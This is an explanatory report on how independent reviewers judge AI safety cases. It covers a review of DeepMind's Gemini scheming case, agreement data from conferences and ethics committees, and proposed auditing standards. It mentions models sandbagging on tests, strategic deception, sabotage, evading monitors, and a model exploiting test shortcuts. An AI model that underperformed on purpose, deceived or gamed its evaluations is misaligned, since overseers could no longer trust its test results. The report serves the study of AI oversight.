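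Safety engineers call this a rebutting defeater, which *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) defines as a reason to believe that a claim is false. An undercutting defeater is only a reason to doubt the claim. The possibility that Gemini sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed on its tests, is an undercutting defeater. The model might still lack the abilities in question, but the tests would no longer be good evidence that it does.

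DeepMind could reply, with some justification, that the outage was an accident and that its argument is about deliberate sabotage. An accident shows that controls can miss a harmful change, but a saboteur would also have to find one and submit it without arousing suspicion. However, the top claim covers any misaligned model, scheming or not, and the reviewers understood that DeepMind had deliberately made it that broad. A saboteur could also disguise a harmful change as an honest mistake.

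So I think the counter-example refutes the supporting claim as written but only weakens a narrower claim about scheming.

 

DeepMind could repair the case by narrowing the top claim, treating a lower level of stealth as dangerous, or providing evidence that its own oversight would catch such a change.

The team's other main example fits the definition less well. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. This loss is less than half of the team's $1 billion threshold, so a reviewer who applied the definition strictly would have to drop the example.

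### Weighing the tests

The reviewers used confirmation theory to judge how strongly the test results supported DeepMind's claims. A result supports a claim if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures the strength of the evidence.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model without expert stealth would fail a task 95% of the time and a model with it would fail 20% of the time. Failure is then almost five times as likely when the model lacks expert stealth, so it is useful evidence that the model lacks it. But a stealthy model might also fail because it plans badly or is sandbagging. If it would fail 80% of the time, the ratio drops to about 1.2 and failure is only weak evidence. Two reviewers could agree on every test result and still disagree about how often a stealthy model would fail.

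Barrett and colleagues declined to report numerical likelihoods because they considered them highly subjective, the tests overlapped, and the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results would carry over to real use. Bloomfield and Rushby have also argued that no single measurement can capture confidence in a case, according to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024).

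The team used five categories, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. It found moderate confirmation that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show the abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak confirmation that the model lacked the stealth and awareness that would matter in deployment.

Another reviewer could easily check some of the reasons. In nine of the eleven situational awareness tasks, the model has to realise that it must change a configuration file, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. Other judgements are less stable. The reviewers treat two of the stealth tasks as nearly uninformative about stealth in one appendix, but as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim in another. Since one team classified the same evidence in two ways, separate teams would probably differ too.

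The reviewers also built three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case does not justify its conclusion. A counter-case does not need to show that harm will occur. The reviewers argued that DeepMind relied too heavily on behavioural tests, that it had not shown human oversight would work, and that testing a model cannot replace checks on the organisation that builds and updates it.

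One argument in the first counter-case would apply to almost any developer. Developers of systems that could cause severe harm typically have to show that the probability of failure is around one in a billion, and the reviewers argue that no known method can establish this by testing a system's behaviour alone. A reviewer who adopted that standard would reject every high-stakes safety case that rests only on behavioural tests.

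The team concluded that the case had important gaps for a decision this critical. It did not estimate the probability of severe harm or assess overall confidence in the top claim because it thought the argument needed repair first. It also praised DeepMind for being unusually explicit about its reasoning and attributed the gaps to the state of the field.

### Evidence the reviewers could not see

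From public documents, the reviewers could not establish which employees used the model, what it had permission to do or how closely anyone supervised it. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had a hazard log, risk targets or other engineering records that it had not published. Their objection that the case lacks these records therefore applies to the public version. A reviewer with inside access might find the records and withdraw the objection, as METR withdrew some of its objections after Anthropic answered them privately, and neither reviewer would have made a mistake.

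Barrett and colleagues recommend some form of open review even when some evidence must stay confidential. Developers would publish the argument's structure, assumptions, limitations and thresholds, along with at least some of the evidence. Other researchers could then test whether similar reasoning holds for another model, which is most of what a persuasive precedent requires.

For the rest, they recommend controlled disclosure. A developer might have good reason to withhold network layouts, monitor designs, security settings or proprietary tests. It should still state that the material exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. Readers could then tell a gap in the argument from withheld material, although they would still have to trust the people who saw it.

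The reviewers acknowledge that public criticism might discourage developers from publishing safety cases. They tried to keep their own criticism constructive, and they suggest that safety cases list the company as the author rather than individual employees, partly because people find criticism uncomfortable to give and receive.

### Google DeepMind's position

Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply. Before the review came out, it had restated the requirement claim in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) and tied it to three threats: sabotage of code, research and decisions. It called this approach to misalignment nascent and set no explicit criteria for accepting risk under it.

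The argument still influenced the company's assessment of Gemini 3 Pro. Outside evaluators found that the model had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in limited circumstances. DeepMind's experts thought this was very unlikely to cause severe harm, because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness. DeepMind also looked for sandbagging and found no examples, though the model sometimes recognised that it was in an artificial environment. These checks partly address one of the reviewers' objections, but they were done on a later model.

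Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published ten days before the date on the review, sets a combined threshold for stealth and situational awareness. DeepMind periodically assesses the remaining misalignment risk of models that reach this threshold, but requires a full safety case only at higher ones. The framework defines internal deployment as release to Google employees, which would have answered one of the reviewers' questions if it had applied to the 2025 case. An internal governance function decides whether the risk is acceptable, and DeepMind accepts that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

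Shah and Farquhar (2026), two members of DeepMind's safety team, wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the stealth and awareness tests are meant to assess what a model can do without monitoring and whether it can evade monitors when a task requires difficult reasoning. They did not mention the review.

### Whether another team would agree

A second team using Assurance 2.0 would probably notice many of the same defects in the document. DeepMind left key terms undefined, the top claim is broader than the accompanying text, and no argument connects some of the test results to the claims they are meant to support. Reviewers can check each of these defects against written guidance.

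Another team is less likely to agree with the reviewers where they had to supply something themselves, such as the threshold for severe harm or the scope of the deployment. The reviewers also brainstormed possible routes to harm and counter-cases, then developed the ones they found most promising, and another team might have chosen different ones.

Counting defeaters would still require judgement. Some safety engineers express confidence as the share of defeaters resolved, but the total depends on how a team divides its doubts. The list of 20 includes the worry about sandbagging and poor testing twice, once for stealth and once for situational awareness. A count also gives a fatal objection the same weight as a minor one.

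Before discussing the case, each team member read it alone and wrote down any doubts and whether they thought it was complete. This was meant to prevent groupthink and cover more of the argument. The team similarly recommends that reviewers form their own view of the main risks and the weakest steps before reading the developer's view.

Taken together, the members' separate notes contained many of the problems that the structured review later developed. Members with more experience of AI and safety assurance spotted more problems. The notes also contained a few significant points that the review never developed, including that a model might be partly able to scheme rather than simply able or unable.

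Those notes could have provided a small measurement of agreement, but Barrett and colleagues do not report how many members raised each doubt. The members had also studied the same method the week before, and they then produced a single set of findings. Showing that Assurance 2.0 makes teams agree would take a blind duplicate review, since this was one review by one team.

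## What happens when two panels judge the same submission

Conferences and medical ethics committees have already run the kind of blind duplicate review that could show whether Assurance 2.0 makes teams agree. In the studies with enough submissions to measure agreement, two panels judging the same submission agreed about three-quarters of the time, but they would have agreed nearly two-thirds of the time by chance.

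### The NeurIPS experiments

NeurIPS is a large machine-learning conference that rejects most of the papers it receives. In 2014 the organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. The committees disagreed on 43 (26%) of the 166 papers that received two decisions.

The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 203 of them, or 23%. One committee accepted 206 papers and the other 195, but they had only 99 in common. A paper accepted by one committee therefore had about a 50% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with about 22% for a paper picked at random. If the conference had rerun its whole review process, it would have rejected about half of the papers it had accepted.

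Seven years later, the 2014 organisers checked what had become of the papers. They found no correlation between reviewers' quality scores and later citations for accepted papers, but they did find one for rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. They concluded that the process had been good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting good ones, although citations are only a rough measure of quality. They also warned against trying to remove subjective judgement from reviewing.

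The 2021 analysis suggests that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions. Reviewers can usually tell a strong paper from a hopeless one, but a stricter conference has to choose among many strong papers. Reviewers of safety cases would probably also disagree most about cases close to the threshold, where their advice matters most.

### Correcting for chance

Suppose two committees each accept 22.5% of papers by drawing lots. They will both accept about 5% of the papers (0.225 × 0.225) and both reject about 60% (0.775 × 0.775), so they will agree 65% of the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa is a common correction for this:

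κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 if the reviewers always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance.

In 2014 the committees agreed on 123 of 166 papers, so the observed agreement (p_o) is 0.741. With an acceptance rate of 22.5%, the agreement expected by chance (p_e) is 0.651. Kappa is therefore about 0.26, which means the committees' agreement was only about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect.

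This kappa is probably a little too low, because the 22.5% acceptance rate seems to be wrong for the duplicated papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* found that about half of the accepted papers would have changed in 2014 too. Since the committees disagreed on 43 papers, this means each accepted roughly 43 of the 166, or 26%. Chance agreement then falls to 0.616 and kappa rises to about 0.33.

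In 2021, kappa was 0.34, or 0.31 without the 118 papers that authors withdrew. So the committees seem to have been about as consistent as in 2014, even though the conference had grown.

Conference reviewers may agree less than safety reviewers because they have many papers to read and limited time for each, whereas a safety reviewer may spend months on one case. But conference reviewers mostly come from the same field and can see the whole paper, which could make them agree more.

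### Ethics committees

The work of research ethics committees is closer to safety review. They read a plan for research on people, decide whether the risks to participants are acceptable, and usually ask for changes. British committees can give a favourable opinion, an unfavourable one, or a provisional one if the researchers must first change something or supply more information.

*Consistency in Research Ethics Committee decision-making* (Angell, Sutton and colleagues) compared three English committees that each reviewed the same 18 applications in 2004 and 2005. One committee took the lead on each application, and the applicant received only its decision. The other two reviewed the application as an unmarked dummy among their ordinary work, though members may sometimes have guessed it was one. All three committees agreed on 11 of the 18 applications. On one, they gave three different answers: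 unfavourable, provisional, and outside the committee's remit.

The table compares these results with the NeurIPS experiments. The ethics figures for observed and chance agreement are averages over pairs of committees. They count the only favourable decision as provisional, as Angell and colleagues did.

| Comparison | Submissions | Observed agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
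| NeurIPS 2014 | 166 | 74% | 62% | 0.33 |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 882 | 77% | 65% | 0.34 |
| Three ethics committees | 18 | 76% | 66% | 0.29 |

The three kappas are close, but this may be luck. With only 18 applications, the 95% confidence interval for the ethics committees runs from −0.06 to 0.73, so their true level of agreement could be anywhere from no better than chance to quite good. A study of AI safety cases would also have a small sample, since a handful of developers produce only a few each year.

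For *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016) submitted the same planned trial to 12 British committees, whose members did not know their decisions would be compared. The trial would test two common ways of feeding premature babies during blood transfusions against each other, and would enrol each baby unless the parents opted out.

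Nine committees approved the trial after some changes, and three rejected it, all objecting to the opt-out. One of the three wrote that opt-out consent "is not a concept that the Committee recognises", while several other committees raised no concerns about it. The researchers gave standardised answers to the committees' questions, so differences in what the committees were told probably don't explain the split. But the researchers were also testing whether their preferred design would be accepted, and they had decided in advance to defend the opt-out rather than change it.

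Having several committees review the same protocol can show that they disagree, but not how they would treat other kinds of research. It also can't provide a useful kappa, which requires a range of stronger and weaker submissions.

Similar splits arose in a European study of the genetics of sepsis, which was not designed to look for them. According to *Methodological challenges in European ethics approvals for a genetic epidemiology study*, Italy and Israel both had national guidance, yet local institutions interpreted it differently and only some of the centres that wanted to take part got approval. Written guidance evidently does not guarantee consistent decisions if each institution applies it alone.

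### Did comparing decisions change later ones?

The Health Research Authority, created in 2011, oversees ethics committees in England. It has run its own comparisons, which an earlier body began in 2008. In these "shared ethical debates", several committees reviewed the same application, usually a real one that had already received a decision. An analyst compared the minutes, and the committees received a report.

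In *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, Trace and Kolstoe (2017) analysed two of these exercises. In one, 15 committees considered a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections. Nine gave a provisional opinion and six an unfavourable one, and the minutes did not make clear why committees chose one over the other. In the other exercise, 20 committees considered a study of boxes meant to make it safer for babies to sleep beside their parents. Fifteen gave a provisional opinion and five an unfavourable one.

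The committees' reasons varied even more. They raised 130 different themes about the herbal medicine trial, and only eight of these came up in more than half of the committees. Trace and Kolstoe scored each committee by the share of its themes that most other committees also raised. The score averaged 0.23 for the herbal medicine trial and 0.35 for the sleep boxes. They also applied it to the 12 committees in the neonatal study, where it averaged 0.32.

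This score does not measure how important a theme is, so the only committee to notice a fatal flaw would score worse than one that noticed only the obvious problems. The exercises also differed from real reviews. Committees knew they were being compared, which seems to have led some to comment too much and others hardly at all. They could not question the researchers, and a conversation might have changed some of the unfavourable opinions.

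Weak evidence suggests that committees became more consistent over the years. After more than twenty exercises, *Reviewing code consistency is important* (Trace and Kolstoe) reported that decisions had become broadly more consistent but that the reasons in the minutes still varied widely. It gave no figures for the trend. It also had no comparison group, and the authority was issuing guidance and templates over the same period, so the exercises may not have caused the improvement. In five exercises, the administrator noted that no committee had explicitly referred to the authority's guidance, although relevant guidance existed.

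If two committees reached the same decision for unrelated reasons, it would be hard to use as precedent, because a third committee would learn which way to vote but not what to look for in the next application.

In late 2023 the HRA tested an alternative to these exercises, an online survey in which individual members gave their views on a current ethical question. According to its annual report for 2023–24, the exercises were hard to fit into busy meetings, took many hours to analyse and produced reports too late, and suitable applications were hard to find. The survey reached 207 members, compared with about 140 in a typical earlier exercise, and returned results much faster. But its aim was to build consensus, and a survey of individuals cannot show whether two committees would decide the same case differently.

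### Scoring twelve AI safety frameworks

AI developers' safety frameworks are public, which makes them easier to compare than their safety cases. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, giving 780 scores in all. Each score was one of seven values from 0% to 100%. The weighted totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

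The team did not measure how well independent scorers agreed. One researcher initially scored three of the four groups of criteria, and another scored the fourth. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. The revisions probably corrected mistakes, but they removed the evidence of how often the scorers would have differed. People who check an existing score are also likely to stay closer to it than people who score independently.

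Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable evaluators might disagree, for example about whether a company has addressed a criterion "partially" (25%) or "moderately" (50%). Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, another project that rates developers, gave Google DeepMind the same score but gave Meta only 5%. AI Lab Watch also counted things such as published safety research, while Stelling and colleagues counted only commitments in the frameworks, so the difference is not a failure of inter-rater agreement. A reader who saw only the two Meta scores could easily think one team had made a mistake.

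Testing agreement here would take fairly little work. Two new scorers could rescore a random 100 of the 780 judgements with the published checklists, without looking at the published scores. They would need to measure agreement with weighted kappa, which treats 25% against 50% as a smaller disagreement than 0% against 100%. Ideally, neither scorer would work at SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, because it had helped G42 write the framework that came third.

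### How a duplicate review of a safety case could run

A duplicate review of a confidential safety case would need more care, mainly because reviewers ask the developer questions. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen about one report, and the private answers led it to drop several objections. Two teams that ask different questions will judge different evidence, but sharing every answer from the start would show each team what the other is worried about.

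One way round this is to collect ratings at several points:

1. The developer freezes one version of the safety case and gives both teams the same unredacted file.
2. The teams rate each claim on the same written scale and record their reasons, without seeing each other's work or any internal review.
3. Each team questions the developer separately, then rates the claims again.
4. The teams exchange all their questions, answers and ratings, rate the claims a last time, and write down what they still dispute.

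If the teams disagree at step 2, they have read the same file differently. If they agree at step 2 but not at step 3, the private answers probably caused the disagreement. A disagreement that remains after step 4 is probably about judgement, since both teams then have the same information.

The developer should not be able to choose the more favourable review, so the teams could draw lots beforehand to decide which one counts. Each English ethics application similarly had one lead committee.

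Ratings of individual claims would be more informative than overall verdicts. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about risk in at least four of its five reviews, so a second reviewer who always agreed with Anthropic would match METR most of the time. If two reviewers each approved 95 of 100 safety cases and disagreed on eight, their raw agreement would be 92%. Chance alone would give 90.5%, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only 0.16.

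METR's ratings of individual claims were more evenly divided. In its first review of the Opus 4.6 report, it found significant issues with the rigour of eight of the 15 claims. If a second team had also faulted eight, and the two teams had given the same rating to 11 of the 15, raw agreement would be 73%, about the same as at NeurIPS in 2014. Kappa would be higher, at about 0.46, because chance agreement would be only about 50%. But the claims all concern one model and are not independent tests, since a single doubt about the alignment assessment can affect several of them.

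### What it would cost

The most obvious drawback of a second panel is the time it takes. Barrett and colleagues needed roughly four person-months for one safety case using only public documents, so a duplicate would take about as much again. NeurIPS could duplicate the reviews of a tenth of its submissions with about a tenth more work, but for a company that publishes two to four risk reports a year, duplicating even one review would add between a quarter and a half to the year's reviewing.

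Using two panels involves more work and risk for a confidential safety case than for a conference submission. The developer must negotiate a second agreement, answer two sets of questions and check two reviews for material to redact. It must also give more people access to its secrets, including whoever compares the reviews, and any of them could leak what they read. Some disagreements may be impossible to explain in public without revealing the evidence behind them.

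Reviewers may also be reluctant to take part. When the Health Research Authority asked 88 ethics committees to join the neonatal comparison, 61 declined without giving reasons. AI evaluators have more at stake because they depend on their reputations and on developers' invitations.

A developer could reduce the burden of a second review by having the second team redo only the most disputed section of a report, or read the file on the developer's premises. It could also give the second team only the public version. If that team reached a different conclusion, the redactions might be the reason, but the two teams might have disagreed even with the same version. Finding out which would take at least two teams on each version.

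Evaluators could avoid most of the confidentiality problem by practising on a public or invented safety case, as the ethics committees did with old applications. If the case is invented, its writers can also plant flaws in it and count how many each team finds. That would test whether reviewers are right as well as whether they agree, though reviewers may work differently when they know that nothing depends on the result.

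### Learning from disagreement

Angell and colleagues distinguish disagreements caused by different moral judgements, which may be unavoidable or even desirable, from those caused by carelessness, irrationality or conflicts of interest. Only the second kind clearly needs to be eliminated. *Should the decisions of institutional review boards be consistent?* describes a related dilemma for these boards, the American equivalent of ethics committees. Giving them discretion lets them consider morally relevant facts that a fixed procedure leaves out, but it makes their decisions less consistent.

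Asking two reviewers only whether a safety case contains a test for bioweapons knowledge could get them to agree, but that question matters much less than whether the test is any good.

What to do about a disagreement depends on its cause. If one team misread a table, it can correct its rating. If the teams disagree about whether a test would reveal a dangerous ability, the developer can run a better test. If they disagree only about whether the risk is acceptable, someone with the power to set a threshold has to decide. In the neonatal study, all three rejections were over opt-out consent, so Gale and colleagues could ask for guidance on that one question. They also urged the authority to create a searchable repository of past decisions, and advised researchers to cite supporting precedent when they think an objection is unjustified.

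A split between panels is a reason for caution until its cause is clear, since the developer bears the burden of proof. But giving every panel a veto would block more sound safety cases. If each of two panels independently rejected a sound case 20% of the time, at least one would reject it 36% of the time. A more reasonable rule could require the developer to answer the objection in writing before release and have both panels judge the answer.

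## Common standards for AI reviewers

Reviewers who don't have to defer to each other's decisions can still agree on rules before they start. Governments and technology companies have done this for computer security since the 1990s, under a standard called the Common Criteria. Several groups have now proposed rules for reviewers of frontier AI. Most of these rules cover how to carry out a review, and hardly any set a limit on acceptable risk.

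### How the Common Criteria works

A company that wants a certificate for a smart card first writes a security target, which states what the card protects, which threats it should resist and what its maker assumes about its surroundings. A laboratory licensed by a national certification body checks the card against this document. The laboratory follows the Common Methodology, a companion standard that divides the work into small numbered steps and has evaluators record verdicts of pass, fail or inconclusive.

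The laboratory sets out its evidence and reasoning in an evaluation technical report, which normally stays confidential. If the certification body accepts the findings, it issues a certificate and publishes a certification report. Customers can read in the published report which version of the card the laboratory examined, against which requirements and under which assumptions, without seeing the card's design.

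A second laboratory sometimes needs more than the public report. For example, a smart card's software runs on a chip that another laboratory may have already evaluated, and the second laboratory can't judge the card without knowing how far to trust the chip. The first laboratory therefore shares a cut-down version of its technical report in confidence. A later reviewer could have learned from a similar document why METR dropped its question about Opus 4.6's refusals. AI developers would probably resist such sharing more than chip makers do, since chip makers want card makers to buy their chips.

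Formal interpretations are the closest thing to precedent in this system. When laboratories read a requirement differently, one of them can ask its certification body or the committee in charge of the requirement for an answer. The National Information Assurance Partnership, which runs the American scheme, publishes its answers as "technical decisions". Each one describes the problem and the resolution, and later evaluations under the same requirements have to follow it. The decision doesn't need to name the product being evaluated when the question came up.

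METR's objection to the lowest option in Anthropic's staff survey would be easy to put in this form, but no organisation has the authority to issue such interpretations to AI reviewers.

Governments and industry groups write protection profiles, which list the security requirements for a type of product, such as firewalls. The Common Methodology does not set these requirements. In 2002, Windows 2000 was certified at the fourth of seven evaluation assurance levels, against a profile written for well-managed users who were not hostile. The level reflected how thoroughly the laboratory had checked the product against that profile, so the certificate gave little assurance to a customer who expected hostile users, even if the laboratory had done everything right.

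Governments that share an evaluation method still do not accept all of each other's work. Since 2014, the worldwide recognition agreement has covered only evaluations against a jointly agreed profile or at the two lowest levels. For deeper evaluations, countries wanted agreement on both the requirements for each type of product and how to check them.

### Four assurance levels for frontier AI

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for AI companies. Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing. Auditors would check a company's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, regulations and the industry's best practice. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI.

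The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. As with the Common Criteria, a high level does not mean a good result, since an auditor could be very confident that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor does | What could still escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; several versions of a model through an online interface, and some internal information | Runs its own tests and interviews key staff | Abilities that are hard to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
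| AAL-2, moderate | Months; unredacted safety cases, sample logs, computing records and staff from several departments | Repeats some of the company's tests and compares policy with practice | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Monitors continuously and verifies every material part of the safety case | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
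| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | Has several independently selected teams look for active deception | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 would cost several million dollars a year, and neither was technically feasible in January 2026. They suggest that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if companies and funders invest heavily.

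The levels would help readers see when two reviews only appear to contradict each other. If one auditor finds no problem at AAL-1 and another finds a hidden training run at AAL-3, neither has necessarily made a mistake, because the first took the company's word about its training. Barrett and colleagues' review of Google DeepMind's safety case would not reach even AAL-1, however careful it was, because the reviewers had no special access to the model.

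Under the proposal, an auditor should also draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access to evidence without adequate justification, as financial auditors do. Two reviewers who followed this rule would be less likely to disagree just because one gave the company the benefit of the doubt.

Each conclusion would also name the model version, safety settings and type of release on which it rests, and would lapse or drop to a lower level after a material change. According to the proposal, nobody has agreed how large a change must be to count as material.

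It proposes that every audit report state its scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Another auditor with the unredacted report and the same access should be able to repeat the key steps. The company's board, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report. The company could publish a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. An arbitrator or standards body would settle disputes over redaction.

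The required public summary covers only the scope, the assurance level and the conclusions. Unless the company published more, an outside reviewer would learn that an auditor had accepted the Alder case but not why. The reasoning could guide later auditors only if they had access to the full report.

### Reviewing compliance with a company's own rules

In 2025, Homewood and colleagues proposed a narrower review, in which an outsider checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework. Their proposal covers six questions: who the reviewers are, what information they consider, how they assess compliance, what they disclose, how the findings affect development, and when the review happens. The proposal includes a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive answer to each question.

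Compliance reviewers don't need to agree on an acceptable level of risk, because they judge a company against its own framework. Two reviewers should usually agree on whether Alder's developer ran a promised test before release. They could still disagree about whether it kept a promise to run "adequate" tests, and companies word many of their commitments this vaguely. Homewood and colleagues also warn that reviews could expose sensitive information, add costs and damage a company's reputation.

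Illinois and California have both legislated on outside verification, and Illinois has chosen the compliance approach. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that from January 2028 Illinois will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. This will give auditors a steady supply of similar cases, although each company will still largely write the rules its auditor applies.

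### What four other texts ask for

Four shorter texts address AI evaluators or the companies that engage them. The Frontier Model Forum described its members' practices in August 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, which gives advice on running and reporting tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan, published *Best Practice* in July. In September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter about outside reviewers who work inside a developer.

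| Text | Method | Access | Independence | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Rerun tests, review their design or review the whole argument | The minimum necessary for the task | Independent judgement, but no rules on ownership or payment | Clear account of methods, results and limits; no duty to publish |
| OpenAI | Match the test to the claim and check for distorted results | Describes what OpenAI offers, including models' reasoning where needed | No rules | Claim, system, effort and checks, subject to confidentiality |
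| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Detailed steps for automated tests | No rules | No rules | Settings, failed attempts and uncertainty |
| AI Evaluator Forum | Leaves reasonable methods to the evaluator | Same as highly privileged employees, except for customers' and other outsiders' data | No ownership by developers, other significant business with them or pay that depends on findings | Findings and evidence, after time-limited redaction |

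The two technical guides could remove some disagreements that do not come from differences in judgement. OpenAI describes a METR test of GPT-5.4 that estimated the length of the tasks the model could complete, measured by the time a person would need. The estimate was about 13 hours at first, and about six after METR excluded runs in which the model had exploited shortcuts in the tests. Without a shared rule about cheating, two evaluators could therefore publish figures from identical runs that differ by a factor of two. If each reported the rule they used, readers could at least see why the figures differed.

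Test results also depend on how many tokens a model can use. When the UK's AI Security Institute gave models ten times as many tokens in simulated cyberattacks, their performance rose by up to 59% and was still rising at the limit. OpenAI therefore wants evaluators to report the token budget, and to call a result a lower bound if performance was still rising when the budget ran out.

Evaluators often adjust their instructions to a model until it performs well. If they then report its score on the same questions, the score may be too high. As a starting point, the international network suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustment and reserving the other 20–30% for the final result. It also tells evaluators who use an AI system to grade answers to compare a sample of its grades with human grades.

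But the network's document excludes much of what goes into a safety case: trials of how much a model helps people, attacks on safeguards, tests of AI agents and the interpretation of results. It would cover neither piece of evidence in the Alder case, the volunteer trial and the two-week attack on the filters. OpenAI's guidance covers safeguards but leaves open how outsiders should evaluate misalignment, the subject of three of METR's five reviews of Anthropic.

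The sharpest conflict is over access. The Frontier Model Forum would give assessors only the minimum information necessary and protect training data and model weights. The open letter would give embedded evaluators the same systems, data and physical spaces as senior staff doing comparable work. Under the forum's rule, someone has to decide what is necessary before the reviewer knows where the problems are. The letter's rule avoids this problem but puts far more of a company's secrets at risk.

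Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that an evaluator's access shapes its whole methodology. OpenAI gave different terms to the four outside assessors it announced in November 2026. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Apollo Research was to work inside the company for four months, while Transluce could use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI had approved in advance. If those two disagree, readers will have trouble telling whether they judged the evidence differently or saw different evidence.

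Standard terms at least make such differences visible. Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions that the open letter cites as an example. It calls for evaluators to disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest, and gives 20 business days as the minimum that an independent evaluation often needs. NPR reported SecureBio's disclosure that it had agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model and received four. The standard did not get SecureBio more time, but anyone comparing its findings with another evaluator's can take the short evaluation period into account.

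The open letter is also the only one of the four to say what should happen when reviewers disagree. It recommends that companies embed several organisations and encourage them to report how their conclusions differ from each other's and from those of the company's employees. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that reviews of safety cases vary with the reviewer's expertise and analytical framework, and that a lack of technical standards makes test results hard to compare.

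### The missing rules on what is safe enough

None of the four texts sets a level of acceptable risk. Brundage and colleagues don't set one either, and say that no universally accepted, sufficiently detailed criteria exist for auditing frontier AI. They note that existing regulations mostly require companies to have some safety policy but contain few substantive standards for judging it.

A common threshold would solve only part of this. If a government required Alder to add less than one in ten million to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people, reviewers would still have to decide whether Alder's volunteer trial is good enough evidence. They also need a rule for what evidence is good enough, and the existing guidance mostly tells them to explain their choice.

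For biological risk, a protection profile for frontier models could specify which kinds of attacker a developer must consider, how many volunteers a trial needs, and how long testers must spend attacking the filters. Reviewers could then reject Alder's trial for the same reason, and the developer could find out beforehand that it was too small. Experience with deeper evaluations under the Common Criteria suggests that such detail matters more than another general statement about rigour.

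The drawback is that developers might aim to meet the profile instead of aiming for safety. Standards bodies usually take years to revise a standard, and AI abilities change within months. Brundage and colleagues would deal with this by keeping the goals general and durable while auditors update their methods. That is sensible, but a common standard does less to make auditors agree when they have more freedom over methods. Published interpretations could restore some of that agreement, since a committee can answer one question about volunteer trials much faster than it can rewrite a profile.

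### Choosing a lenient reviewer

Even good standards leave room for judgement, and a developer that picks its own reviewer can exploit this. Suppose three reviewers would each independently reject a certain unsafe system 80% of the time. A developer that needs only one approval and can try all three has about a 49% chance of getting it (1 − 0.8³). If all three always reached the same verdict, the chance would be 20%, the same as with a single reviewer.

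In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl thinks competition would make reviewers more lenient. His main example is the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks packaged loans together and paid an agency to rate the package. If an employee of one agency thought a package did not deserve the top rating, AAA, the bank could take it to a more lenient competitor. A strict agency would have lost business immediately, whereas the penalties for lax ratings came about a decade later and were too small to threaten any agency's survival.

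Customers may not correct this. People who buy a building usually want it to meet a strict fire code, since they could lose the building. Scholl argues, however, that some AI buyers would prefer a verifier with minimal demands, because much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

Scholl is criticising a plan promoted by Fathom, a nonprofit led by Andrew Freedman. Under the plan, the government sets safety outcomes and licenses independent organisations to verify that developers meet them. Developers that choose to take part get some protection from liability. Supporters' main answer to the worry that verifiers will be lenient is that a verifier can lose its licence if the systems it approves fail to meet the government's standards. Scholl replies that the credit rating agencies also had government certification.

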